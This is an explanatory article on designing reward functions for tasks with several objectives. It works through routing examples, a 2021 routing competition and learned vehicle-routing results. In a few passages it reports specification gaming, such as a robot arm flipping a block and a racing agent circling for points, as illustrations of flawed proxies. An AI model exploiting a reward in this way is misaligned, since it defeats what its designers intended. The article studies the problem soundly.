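# Reward specification for tasks with several objectives: why different proxy rewards produce different behaviour, and how designers choose between them

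## Reward functions, objectives and proxies

Reward specification, or reward design, means writing a scoring rule for a machine's behaviour so that the highest-scoring behaviour is the one people want. It matters equally in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, and in planning, where a program searches for a good route or schedule. Control engineers speak instead of minimising a cost, and economists of maximising a utility. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* that a cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and that a utility corresponds to the reward summed over a whole run.

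Most real tasks have several conflicting objectives, but most search procedures need a single number to maximise. The designer therefore has to combine the objectives into one number, and two equally sensible ways of doing so can produce machines that behave quite differently.

### The basic terms

A robot that carries parcels from a hospital's loading bay to a ward, for example, must arrive, avoid collisions and waste no time. Its **policy** is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, such as braking when a person stands within two metres. One run from the bay to the ward is a **trajectory**. The same policy produces many trajectories because the corridors are empty at some hours and crowded at others.

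A **reward function** gives a number to each step of a run, such as −1 for every second, −500 for a collision and +300 on arrival. The **return** is the sum of these numbers over the run. A 60-second run without a collision has a return of 240, and the same run with one collision has a return of −260. An **optimiser** is any procedure that searches for the policy with the highest average return, such as a reinforcement learning program that tries policies and adjusts them, or a route solver that works from a map. Many learning programs also discount, counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. For tasks that end, such as a drive or a delivery, Knox and colleagues regard the plain sum as the proper definition of return and discounting as an aid to learning.

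The reward in this example is a **weighted sum** of three terms (seconds, collisions and arrivals) with fixed weights. The weights imply an **exchange rate** in which one collision counts as much as 500 seconds of delay.

### What the optimiser responds to

Suppose the robot can take either of two routes. The main corridor takes 60 seconds and brings a collision on 5 runs in 100. A back passage takes 90 seconds and brings a collision on 1 run in 100. If the robot carries on after a bump, the average returns are

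- main corridor: 300 − 60 − 0.05 × 500 = 215
- back passage: 300 − 90 − 0.01 × 500 = 205

and the optimiser picks the main corridor. With a collision penalty of 1,000 the figures become 190 and 200, and it picks the back passage. The switch comes at 750. The back passage costs 30 extra seconds and prevents 0.04 collisions per run, so it buys safety at a price of 750 seconds per collision. Any reward that values a collision at less than that will send the robot down the busy corridor. The designer may never have thought about the figure 750, but the two weights settle the matter all the same.

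A reward function therefore ranks every possible policy by its average return, and a perfect optimiser's choice depends only on this ranking. Multiplying all three weights by ten changes the returns to 2,150 and 2,050, but the same policy ranks first. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe the weights as an arrow whose direction matters but whose length does not, so a reward with *n* weights leaves the designer *n* − 1 real choices. For the hospital robot, the two choices are how many seconds a collision is worth and how many an arrival is worth.

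However, Knox warns in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that adding a constant to the reward for every step can change which policy is best in tasks where runs can differ in length. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for each second, a second in the corridor earns +1 instead of −1, and the robot gets the most reward by circling outside the ward until time runs out.

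The rule about multiplying has an exception. Some learning methods add a bonus for random behaviour, to keep the program from settling too early on one habit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists exactly which changes to a reward leave various kinds of policy unchanged, and for policies with such a bonus, multiplication by a constant is not one of them. The bonus is one more term in the sum, so multiplying the other terms by ten makes it ten times less important.

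A reward can put single runs in the right order and still rank policies wrongly, because a policy produces a mixture of runs. Knox gives three drives the returns 10 (the car arrives), 0 (it stays parked) and −50 (it crashes), which is a sensible order. A policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time then has an average return of 4, which places it above staying parked, although most passengers would probably rather stay parked. If the crash counted −100, the three drives would keep the same order, but the policy would average −1 and rank below staying parked. Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that, where chance plays a part, knowing which of two runs is better is not enough to determine the best policy, which also depends on how much better that run is.

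### Intended objective, proxy reward and evaluation metric

The **intended objective** is what the hospital wants, including parcels delivered to the ward, nobody hurt, and many things no one has written down, such as the robot keeping clear of a bed being taken to surgery. The **proxy reward** is the formula that the optimiser maximises. The **evaluation metric** is the measure people use afterwards to judge the robot, such as the share of parcels that arrive within five minutes.

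A proxy usually differs from the intended objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes this in its mathematical model, where the machine optimises an approximation because the designer's true reward is too complex to write out exactly. The difference can go unnoticed for a long time. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. Her reward produces the behaviour she wants on lawns and dirt paths, the only terrain she expects. Then the robot meets lava, which her reward does not penalise, and drives into it. Her tests could not have revealed the fault, because rewards with and without a lava penalty produce identical behaviour wherever there is no lava.

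In other cases the gap between the proxy and the objective shows at once. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues add that a weak optimiser may never find such a trick, and so may land closer to what the designer meant. A proxy that has worked well for years can therefore fail when someone installs a better search algorithm.

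The main reason to keep the metric separate from the reward is that the two together show whether bad behaviour comes from the reward or from the optimiser. Suppose a trained car crashes often. If its return is higher than a careful driver's, the reward is at fault, because it ranks the crashing policy above careful driving. If its return is lower, the optimiser has failed to find a policy that is better under the same reward. Knox and colleagues, who devised a set of sanity checks for driving rewards, examined eight published driving studies that had mixed learning aids into their rewards. Only three reported the return of their trained policies. The other five used different measures of performance, which left open whether frequent collisions came from poor optimisation or from the reward.

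A metric also differs from the intended objective. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the software hands over control or a safety driver takes it. As Knox and colleagues point out, a nervous safety driver lowers this figure but raises the distance per collision. Neither figure accounts for comfort or fuel. If a company trains its cars to score well on the metric, the metric becomes a proxy reward and has all the same faults.

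### Three decisions in writing a reward

A designer decides which quantities to measure, how to combine them, and what to add so that the optimiser can learn at all. Each decision can change the best policy by itself. Designers tend to make all three in one formula, which makes errors hard to trace.

Shi and Knox advise designers to list their objectives and ask why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, which trip duration in seconds measures directly. "Drive safely" is harder to measure. It leads to "minimise collisions", for which they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This signal is workable but imperfect, because an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian also produces a high peak, and a slow scrape along a parked car hardly registers.

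Even progress towards the destination is awkward to measure. An obvious measure is the fraction of the route the car has covered. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and does not start the rest. Both average one half on this measure, but the researchers would much prefer the second car for their own commutes. No choice of weights can fix this, because both cars have the same score before weighting.

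**How to combine the measurements.** In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a reward for a car crossing an intersection, which Knox and colleagues reproduce: −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the far side. Ignoring discounting, the penalty for one collision equals the penalty for 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds of waiting, and cancels the reward for ten successful crossings. Changing the collision penalty to −100 would raise the equivalent wait to 2,000 seconds, although the reward would still use the same measurements.

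Designers also choose how to combine the terms. In a sum, a good score on one term can make up for a bad score on another. If success requires both arriving and hitting nothing, a fast trip with a collision is a failure, but a plain sum of separate terms for arrival and collisions does not express that requirement.

A robot that receives no reward until it reaches the ward may wander for a very long time before it gets any useful signal. Designers therefore add rewards along the way, a practice known as **reward shaping**. In a well-known failure of this practice, from the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the aim was to finish quickly, but the program also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course. Krakovna and colleagues report that the best policy under that reward was to go round in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

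Shaping can be harmless if it takes a particular form. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds to each step's reward the potential after the step minus the potential before it. With discounting, the potential after the step is multiplied by the discount factor. If the potential is minus the robot's distance to the ward in metres, each metre towards the ward earns 1 point and each metre away loses 1 point, so a loop earns nothing. Over a whole run the intermediate potentials cancel, and provided the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ at the starting point remains. A robot that starts 80 metres away collects 80 extra points by any route. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The reward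 for the green blocks lacked this property, because a boat that returned to its starting point kept the points.

Designers of driving rewards have mostly not taken this precaution. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications they surveyed used shaping. They examined eight of these 13 in detail, and none stated which part of the reward was shaping and which part measured the outcome. One of the surveyed rewards penalises the car slightly for changing lanes. This is usually a reasonable hint about good driving, but a bad one when a pedestrian is behaving erratically at the kerb. A fuel term also discourages sudden bursts of speed, but the owner wants to save fuel. With correct weights, accepting a little less of one wanted outcome can be worthwhile if it brings more of another, whereas giving up safety for a shaping bonus benefits nobody.

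### Why several objectives are harder than one

The rules of chess supply the reward. If a win earns 1 and any other result earns 0, the average return is the probability of winning, as Knox notes. If a robot in a maze receives −1 per step until it gets out, its average return is minus its average escape time. In both cases, the return corresponds to a quantity that people already care about and can check.

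Knox's version of chess leaves out drawn games. If draws are possible, someone must decide what a draw is worth. With the usual 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, a player who always draws gets the same average reward as one who wins half the games and loses the other half. A player who needs a win to take the tournament would not value the two equally. Designers avoid this choice in chess only because scoring conventions already set the value of a draw.

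Driving has no such convention. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car, which are measured in units that can't be converted into one another. Breaking the law alone can result in lost money, hours in court or time in prison. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and cyclists would also each set the weights differently, and the right weights may vary by region.

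One way to compare objectives is to convert them all to money. Governments already do this for risk. The US Department of Transportation, for example, converts small changes in the risk of death into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is valued at $18 an hour, or 30 cents a minute, saving one minute justifies an added risk of death of at most about 1 in 39 million. Many people will find such a figure uncomfortable, and researchers dispute whether a single number can always represent this kind of judgement. But a reward with a term for time and none for risk still involves such a judgement, because it treats any risk as worth taking to save a second.

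## One routing task written as several rewards

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every customer once and returns to its starting point. In the version with **time windows**, each customer also names an interval for the visit. A van that arrives early has to wait. If it arrives late, it cannot serve the customer when the window is hard, and it incurs a penalty when the window is soft.

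If a tour can reach every customer within their time window, the planner only has to minimise distance. Customers who choose their windows independently can easily make such a tour impossible, and the planner must then decide whom to leave out. Route planners usually do this by giving each customer a **prize**, the value earned by serving that customer. The task then has two objectives, collecting prizes and reducing travel, and there are several standard ways to formulate them.

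### Three standard forms

Feillet, Dejax and Gendreau (2005), in *Traveling Salesman Problems with Profits*, classified these problems by where the two objectives appear, since each can be part of the quantity to optimise or can act as a constraint. Angelelli, Bazgan and colleagues, in *Complexity and approximation for Traveling Salesman Problems with profits*, give the exact formulas. If *P* is the total prize of the customers served and *T* is the time of the quickest tour that serves them, the three forms are

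- **profitable tour:** make *P* − *T* as large as possible
- **orienteering:** make *P* as large as possible while *T* stays within a fixed limit
- **prize-collecting, or quota:** make *T* as small as possible while *P* reaches a fixed minimum

The profitable tour objective is a weighted sum of prize and time. As written, one unit of prize offsets one unit of time, so the planner has to add a weight unless both are measured in the same unit, such as money. Orienteering has no weight, but the planner has to choose the time limit, which is easy if a driver's shift ends at five o'clock and harder otherwise. The quota form needs a minimum prize, which might come from a contract.

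*An Exact ε-constraint Method for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Bérubé, Gendreau and Potvin, 2007) traces the orienteering problem to a study of competitions in that sport, and the prize-collecting form to a model for scheduling a steel rolling mill. Angelelli and colleagues warn that some authors use "prize-collecting" for what others call the profitable tour, so a reader comparing results from two papers should check the formulas first.

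The form also affects how hard the best tour is to find. Suppose every customer lives at the end of a separate road from the depot. In the profitable tour form, the planner can consider each customer alone and serve those whose prize exceeds the cost of the round trip, so the time needed to find the best tour grows only in proportion to the number of customers. Under a time limit, time spent on one customer is unavailable for the others, and the planner has to solve a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. Angelelli and colleagues prove that orienteering and the quota form are NP-hard even on this simple map, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

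Prizes can be something other than money, and they can change over time. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to the Orienteering Problem with Time Windows*, Gama and Fernandes (2021) plan days out for tourists. The prize is the score a tourist gives to a museum or monument, and the time window is its opening hours. In Armaselu (2020), *An APX for the Maximum-Profit Routing Problem with Variable Supply*, trucks collect goods that pile up at a steady rate while the window is open. A later visit therefore collects more, but a visit after the window closes collects nothing. Profit is the quantity collected minus the distance driven, and Armaselu points out that a tour may collect the most goods and still be less profitable than a shorter one.

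### Three customers on one road

A small example shows how much the choice of reward can change a van's route. The depot is at position 0 on a straight road, with customer A at +2, B at +4 and C at −6. The van covers one unit per minute. Every customer's time window opens at minute 0. A's closes at minute 4, B's at minute 6 and C's at minute 8. The prizes are 4 for A, 5 for B and 12 for C. Service takes no time, and every tour ends at the depot.

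No tour serves all three on time. If the van goes to A first, it arrives at minute 2 and cannot reach C before minute 10, two minutes after C's window has closed. If it goes to C first, it arrives at minute 6 and cannot reach A before minute 14. With hard windows, this leaves four sensible plans:

- stay at the depot, for no prize and no travel
- serve A, for a prize of 4 and 4 minutes of travel
- serve A and B, for a prize of 9 and 8 minutes
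- serve C, for a prize of 12 and 12 minutes

Serving B alone takes as long as serving both A and B but earns less. The table gives the best plan under nine scoring rules. The last three rules treat the windows as soft, give the full prize for a late visit, and don't penalize travel.

| Scoring rule | Best plan | Prize | Travel (minutes) | Lateness (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard windows** | | | | |
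| Most prize | C | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Most customers | A, B | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Prize minus travel time | A, B | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Prize minus twice the travel time | Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Least travel for a prize of at least 4 | A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Most prize within 10 minutes of travel | A, B | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| **Soft windows** | | | | |
| Prize minus 1 per minute late | A, B, C | 21 | 20 | 6 |
| Prize minus 1.5 per minute late | A, C | 16 | 16 | 2 |
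| Prize minus 3 per minute late | C | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The nine rules produce six different plans for the day, and in one of them the van never leaves. C is worth more than A and B together, so a dispatcher who adds up prizes sends the van toward C, while one who counts customers sends it the opposite way, toward A and B.

When each minute of travel costs one point, A and B score 9 − 8 = 1. A alone, C alone and staying at the depot all score 0, so a 12-minute trip to the most valuable customer scores the same as doing no work. At two points per minute, every tour scores below zero (−4 for A, −7 for A and B, −12 for C), so a manager who doubled the weight to save a little fuel would get a plan that leaves the van parked. The best plan jumps from one tour to another as the weight changes, and no weight makes A alone the best.

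A quota does select A alone if the minimum prize is 4. If the minimum rises to 5, the quickest way to meet it is the 8-minute trip to B. The van passes A on the way, but stopping there doesn't change the score, because the quota form gives no credit for prize beyond the minimum. A solver may therefore return a tour that skips A. Such ties arise whenever an objective appears only as a constraint, and a planner who cares which tour is returned has to add a tie-breaking rule.

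With soft windows and a penalty of 1 per minute, the tour A, B, C scores 21 − 6 = 15, against 14 for A, C and 12 for C alone. The van reaches C, the most valuable customer, six minutes late, because going there first would make A and B ten minutes late each. At 1.5 per minute, dropping B from the full tour raises the score from 12 to 13, while C alone still scores 12. At 3 per minute, C alone scores 12 and A, C scores only 10.

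These figures also depend on how the penalty measures lateness. If the reward deducted a flat 5 points for each late customer, the tour of all three would again be best, with a score of 16. But once the van was late for C, it would have no reason to hurry, because an hour's delay would lose the same 5 points as a minute's. If the reward deducts 1 point for each minute late and 1 point for each minute of travel, A, B, C falls to −5 and A, C to −2, and the best plan is again A and B, with a score of 1.

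Rewriting a reward can change which plan an imperfect optimiser picks, even if the best plan stays the same. Some authors turn the profitable tour into a minimisation, in which the cost is travel time plus the prizes missed. A and B then cost 8 + 12 = 20, and each of the other three plans costs 21. Each cost is 21 minus the earlier score, so the order of the plans is unchanged. But Angelelli and colleagues note that the two versions are not equivalent for approximation algorithms, which guarantee only to come within some factor of the best value. In this example, staying at the depot comes within 5% of the lowest cost but earns none of the available profit. An algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of two of the lowest cost could keep the van at the depot every day and still meet that guarantee.

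Hard windows also make the score sensitive to small delays. The van can reach any of the three customers with two minutes to spare if it drives there directly. If it sets off three minutes late, it misses every window, and the highest possible prize falls from 12 to 0. With soft windows and a penalty of 1 per minute, the same delay lowers the best score from 15 to 11, and the best plan becomes visiting only C, one minute late. Chawla and Christou (2023) note more generally in *Online Time-Windows TSP with Predictions* that a slightly poor path to the first customer can make a tour lose all its later reward. Their algorithm plans a tour with slack, so that small errors in the forecast of where and when customers will appear don't have this effect.

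### How a competition put a price on risk

Travel times on real roads vary, so a planner often has to decide whether to attempt a visit that may fail. The scoring rule also determines how much risk is worth taking. *The First AI4TSP Competition* (Bliek, da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition at the 2021 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The competition is a good example because its scoring was simple and its organisers published it in full.

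Entrants had to plan tours on maps of up to 200 locations, including the depot. Each customer had a time window and a prize between 0.01 and 1, which rose with distance from the depot. A van that arrived early waited until the window opened and then collected the full prize. A van that arrived late got no prize and lost 1 point. Every tour also had a time limit, and a van that exceeded it lost *n* points, where *n* was the number of locations on the map. Travel time did not otherwise affect the score. To get each travel time, the simulator multiplied the distance by a random factor between 0.01 and 1, and the final score was the average over many such draws.

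If travel times were certain, this scoring would select the same tours as hard windows, because a late visit earns nothing and loses a point, and the van does better to skip it. Under uncertainty the two differ. Suppose a customer has prize *p* and the van has a probability *q* of arriving on time. The attempt earns *p* with probability *q* and loses 1 with probability 1 − *q*, so its average value is

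*qp* − (1 − *q*)

Skipping the customer earns 0, so the attempt is worthwhile only if *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *p*). At that probability, called the **indifference point**, both options have the same expected reward. The indifference point is 50% for a prize of 1, 67% for 0.5, 80% for 0.25 and 99% for 0.01.

Suppose the next customer is 40 units away and the window closes in 24 minutes. The trip takes up to 40 minutes, with each hundredth of that range equally likely, so the van has a 60% chance of arriving in time. For a customer with a prize of 1, the attempt is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. For a customer with a prize of 0.5, it is worth 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the van should go elsewhere. Because prizes rise with distance from the depot, the van should take more risk to reach the remotest customers and should try the closest ones only when it is nearly certain to arrive in time. The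 organisers said they set the prizes this way to make the problems hard to solve.

If the penalty for a late visit is *L* instead of 1, the same calculation gives an indifference point of *L*/(*L* + *p*). A company that wants its vans to attempt only visits that will succeed at least nine times in ten should therefore set the penalty at nine times the prize.

This derivation ignores the effect on the rest of the tour. A trip that takes longer than average can make the van late for several later customers, losing another point for each, so the true threshold is usually higher than 1/(1 + *p*). The derivation also ignores the time limit, which carries a much heavier penalty. Suppose the van is sure to reach one last customer inside the window, but the detour adds a probability *r* of exceeding the limit. The detour earns *p* and loses *rn* on average, so it is worthwhile only if *r* is less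 than *p*/*n*. For a prize of 1, *r* must be below 5% on a map with 20 points and below 0.5% on a map with 200, because the penalty for returning equally late is ten times as large on the larger map.

ZLI, one of the winning teams, used a cruder threshold. It simulated a separate trip to each customer 1,000 times and discarded every customer for whom at least 10% of the trips broke a rule. This cut the problem from 65 locations to 37. If the only danger is arriving after a customer's time window closes, the cut-off is far stricter than the scoring requires. A customer with a prize of 1 and a 15% chance of a late arrival is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average, but ZLI would have discarded that customer. If the danger is exceeding the time limit, the cut-off is too lenient, since a 10% chance of losing 65 points lowers the expected score by 6.5. ZLI and two other teams nevertheless found the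 best tour, which scored 11.32.

In the other track of the competition, entrants used reinforcement learning to solve 1,000 different maps. During the trial phase, two of the five teams had negative average scores (−6.70 and −13.15), whereas a van that never left the depot would have scored 0. On average, these teams' tours therefore earned less reward than doing nothing, which points to a failure of the optimisers rather than the scoring.

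The results of RISEup, the winning team in that track, show how much search matters when the reward is fixed. Its trained networks scored 10.43. Further training on each individual map raised the score to 10.67, and simulating 3,000 continuations before each move, 600 for each of the five most likely next stops, raised it to 10.77. The Convexers, a team from the first track, then ran their own search method on the same 1,000 maps and scored 10.81, using tours that were fixed in advance and ignored the travel times revealed on the way. Bliek and colleagues report that these fixed tours beat the best learned policy that could adapt.

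### Several vans and a price on rejected customers

In a second experiment, reported in *Learning to Solve Multiple-TSP with Time Window and Rejections*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) changed a weight and trained again. They planned routes for fleets of 5 or 10 vehicles, placing customers at random in a square with sides of length 1 and the depot in the middle. Each time window opened at a random time between 0 and 3 and stayed open for 3 units.

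The system had two neural networks. A "manager" divided the customers among the vehicles, and a "worker" put each vehicle's customers in order. A program then went through each route and removed every customer whom the vehicle would reach too late. These customers counted as rejected. The cost of one vehicle was

route length + β × rejection rate

where the rejection rate is the share of that vehicle's customers whom it had to reject. The cost of the whole fleet was the cost of its worst vehicle. Zhang and colleagues explain that rejections alone would not be enough to choose a route, because routes of very different lengths can have the same rejection rate.

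The weight β sets how heavily the reward penalises rejecting customers relative to driving. With 500 customers and 5 vehicles, each vehicle has about 100 customers, so one rejection adds roughly one percentage point to its rejection rate. If β is 100, the penalty for that rejection equals the penalty for driving the full width of the square. If β is 10, it equals the penalty for driving a tenth of the width. Zhang and colleagues suggest a high β for important customers, whom the fleet should serve almost regardless of distance, and a low β for customers with flexible schedules who can accept another visit. But the same β applies to the whole fleet, so a vehicle may still reject an important customer to serve an unimportant one nearby.

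They trained separate networks with β at 100 and β at 10. The table shows results for 500 customers, averaged over 100 random maps. Lengths and rejection rates are for the worst vehicle. Simulated annealing is an older search method that repeatedly alters a route and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

| Vehicles | Method | Rejected, β = 10 | Length, β = 10 | Rejected, β = 100 | Length, β = 100 |
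|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Network trained on 150 customers | 33.44% | 6.04 | 22.96% | 6.19 |
| 5 | Network trained on 100 customers | 37.47% | 6.12 | 27.61% | 5.79 |
| 5 | Simulated annealing | 35.61% | 5.17 | 33.79% | 6.10 |
| 10 | Network trained on 150 customers | 13.05% | 5.44 | 9.61% | 5.47 |
| 10 | Network trained on 50 customers | 16.00% | 5.20 | 25.86% | 5.44 |
| 10 | Simulated annealing | 26.46% | 5.01 | 22.71% | 6.01 |

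The first row moves in the direction one would expect. When rejections became cheaper, the network rejected more customers and drove a little less. But it made a poor bargain. It saved 0.15 units of driving and rejected another 10.48% of the customers, which costs about 1.05 even when β is only 10. Its total cost was 9.38. The network trained with β at 100 would have cost about 8.49 under the same formula, so the network trained for the wrong weight did better than the one trained for the right weight. (A different vehicle may become the worst one when β changes. But the last window closes at time 6 and no customer is more than 0.71 from the depot, so a route can hardly be longer than 6.7, and the corrected cost could not be much above 9.0.)

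Simulated annealing handled the new weight much better. With 5 vehicles, it cut the route by 0.93 and rejected only 1.82% more customers, which brought its cost to 8.74. Zhang and colleagues write that their method still outperforms simulated annealing when β is 10. The network trained on 150 customers does so for 300 customers and 5 vehicles, with a cost of 6.62 against 7.06, but not for 500 customers. The learned method was much faster, however, taking about a second for each of these maps, while simulated annealing took at least half an hour.

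With 10 vehicles, the network trained on 50 customers showed the opposite of the expected effect. When β fell from 100 to 10, its rejection rate fell from 25.86% to 16.00% and its routes became shorter. The same network's rejection rate also fell with 300 customers, from 8.10% to 2.47%. Someone who saw only these two results might conclude that a heavier penalty causes more rejections.

The better explanation is that the network trained with β at 100 was far from the best solution. It was trained on only 50 customers, and its cost on 500 customers was 31.30. Networks trained on 100 and 150 customers, with the same weight and kind of map, achieved costs of 17.89 and 15.08, so much better routes existed. The error from using the network on problems ten times as large as those it was trained on was bigger than the effect of a tenfold change in the weight.

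This limits what a designer can learn by changing a weight and watching the behaviour. An imperfect optimiser can miss the best policy by a different margin for each weight. Zhang and colleagues' summary, that their networks "basically" reflect the expected change, is fair for many of their results, but choosing β from any single pair of results would be risky. A designer can guard against this by scoring each policy under both weights. If a policy scores worse under its own training weight than the other policy does, the designer needs to look at the training before adjusting the reward.

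### The worst vehicle or the average vehicle

Zhang and colleagues also had to decide how to combine several vehicles' scores into one reward. They used the worst vehicle's score, and in a separate experiment they retrained the system on the average route length and the overall rejection rate. Under the second reward, some vehicles could stay at the depot while others had far too many customers. Using the worst vehicle's score spread the customers more evenly.

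Suppose two vans are available to serve two customers, each 5 minutes from the depot and 2 minutes from each other. One van can serve both customers in 12 minutes while the other stays parked. If each van serves one customer, each drives for 10 minutes. The average driving time per van is 6 minutes in the first plan and 10 in the second, so minimising the average favours using one van. The longest route is 12 minutes in the first plan and 10 in the second, so minimising the longest route favours using both. Using both adds 8 minutes of total driving and shortens the longest route by 2.

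Zhang and colleagues consider the worst-vehicle score friendlier to customers because it guarantees a minimum level of service on every route. It might be less suitable for a firm that wants to limit fuel costs, because improving any route other than the worst one doesn't change the score. If the worst vehicle has to drive for 60 minutes, a detour that lengthens another vehicle's route from 30 minutes to 50 has no effect on the score.

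It can also make results harder to interpret. Suppose one vehicle has a route of length 5 and rejects no customers, and another has a route of length 3 and rejects 10% of its customers. With β at 10, their costs are 5 and 4, so the first vehicle is the worst and the reported rejection rate is 0%. With β at 100, their costs are 5 and 13, so the second vehicle is the worst and the reported rate is 10%, although neither route has changed. Researchers who compare weights under such a score should therefore also report figures for the whole fleet.

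### Learned routing by 2026

The figures from the 2021 competition and from Zhang and colleagues describe the methods of their time. Researchers have since worked on the weaknesses those figures exposed, especially the loss of quality on problems larger than those used in training. *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer* (2026) addresses this loss with learned local search, which improves an existing route step by step. *Towards Generalization-Oriented Models for Vehicle Routing Problems with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) addresses it with networks made of several specialised parts. The field is now large enough to have its own surveys, such as *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026).

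Some recent work focuses on the constraints themselves, such as *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026). In *Learning to Solve Orienteering Problem with Time Windows and Variable Profits*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) study a problem in which the prize grows with the time spent at each stop, so the solver has to choose both the route and the length of every visit. In one example, a robot arm removes defects on an assembly line beside a human worker. The time windows keep the robot and the worker apart, and a longer treatment removes more of the defect. A network proposes the route and a first estimate of the visit times, and an exact procedure then finds the best visit times for that route. Gao and colleagues report better solutions than both earlier learned solvers and recent hand-designed search methods, and a speed-up of up to 6.6 times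 on problems with fewer than 500 stops.

Before each move, their solver masks (blocks) every stop that it could not reach before the window closes or from which it could not return within the time limit. With known travel times, this guarantees a punctual route, so the reward needs no lateness penalty to weigh against the prize. When travel times are random, as in the 2021 competition, a mask can exclude either only the stops that are certain to fail or all those whose risk exceeds some threshold. Choosing that threshold raises the same question about acceptable risk as choosing a penalty.

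## What weights in a sum can and cannot express

For a task with *n* objectives, a weighted sum gives each policy the score

*w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*V*ₙ

where *V*₁ is the average total of the first reward term over a run and *w*₁ is its weight. Quantities the designer wants to keep small, such as travel time, enter with a minus sign. For a delivery van with prize *P* and travel time *T*, the score is *aP* − *bT*. One more minute of travel lowers this score by *b*, and *b*/*a* more units of prize restore it. The exchange rate is therefore the ratio of the two weights. Dividing the whole score by *a* leaves the ranking of plans unchanged and gives a form with a single weight:

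*P* − *wT*

Here *w* is the amount of prize that makes up for one minute of travel.

Weighted sums are popular partly because they are easy to optimise. Weighting the totals at the end gives the same result as weighting the terms at each step and adding them up, so a designer can combine the terms into one reward per step and use any standard learning or planning method. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) shows how other rules lose this property. In a delivery version of its example, a van serves two districts, and the firm judges the day by the district with the lower total. The van can next collect either 4 in each district or 5 in the second district alone. If it has already collected 3 in each, collecting 4 in each is better, because the lower total becomes 7 instead of 3. If it has collected 5 in the first district and nothing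 in the second, collecting 5 in the second is better, because the lower total becomes 5 instead of 4. The best next stop therefore depends on what the van has already collected. In a weighted sum, the earlier totals add the same amount to both options, so they don't affect the choice.

### Where the best plan switches

With hard windows, the three-customer example has four sensible plans, written here as (travel, prize): staying at the depot (0, 0), visiting A (4, 4), visiting A and B (8, 9), and visiting C (12, 12). The table gives their scores at five weights on travel, with the best score in bold.

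| Plan | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.75 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 1.125 | *w* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| A, B | 5 | **3** | **1** | **0** | −1 |
| C | **6** | **3** | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |

Serving C collects 3 more units of prize than serving A and B but takes 4 more minutes, so it is better when 4*w* is less than 3, or *w* is below 0.75. Serving A and B collects 9 units in 8 minutes, so it is better than staying at the depot when *w* is below 9/8, or 1.125. The value of *w* at which the preference between any two plans switches is the difference in prize divided by the difference in travel time.

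The best plan stays the same for *w* between 0.75 and 1.125, because the van cannot serve a fraction of a customer. As *w* rises, each plan's score falls in a straight line, and it falls faster for plans with more travel. The best plan changes only where two of these lines cross. Roijers and colleagues describe the best achievable score as a chain of straight segments, one for each policy that is best at some weight.

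At a crossing, the van's behaviour changes completely. At a weight of 0.74 it drives 6 units to C, and at 0.76 it drives the other way to A and B. This change doesn't show in the score, because both plans score 3 at the switching point. A designer who tries weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 will see the same tour three times and may conclude that the weight hardly matters. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, similarly warn that doubling the reward for a power station's output need not double the output.

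If the intended objective is a weighted sum, a small error in the weight usually lowers the true score only slightly. If the right weight is 0.8 and the designer writes 0.7, the van serves C and gets a true score of 2.4, while serving A and B would have scored 2.6. But the two plans serve entirely different people. If A is a pharmacy and the reward doesn't reflect that, the same error could matter a great deal.

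### A plan that no weight selects

One plan beats another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The trade-off curve consists of the plans that no other plan beats. B alone is not on the curve, because serving both A and B beats it. A alone is on the curve, because the only plan with less travel earns nothing. Yet no value of *w* gives A alone the highest score, because it scores more than staying at the depot only if *w* is below 1, and more than serving both only if *w* is above 1.25.

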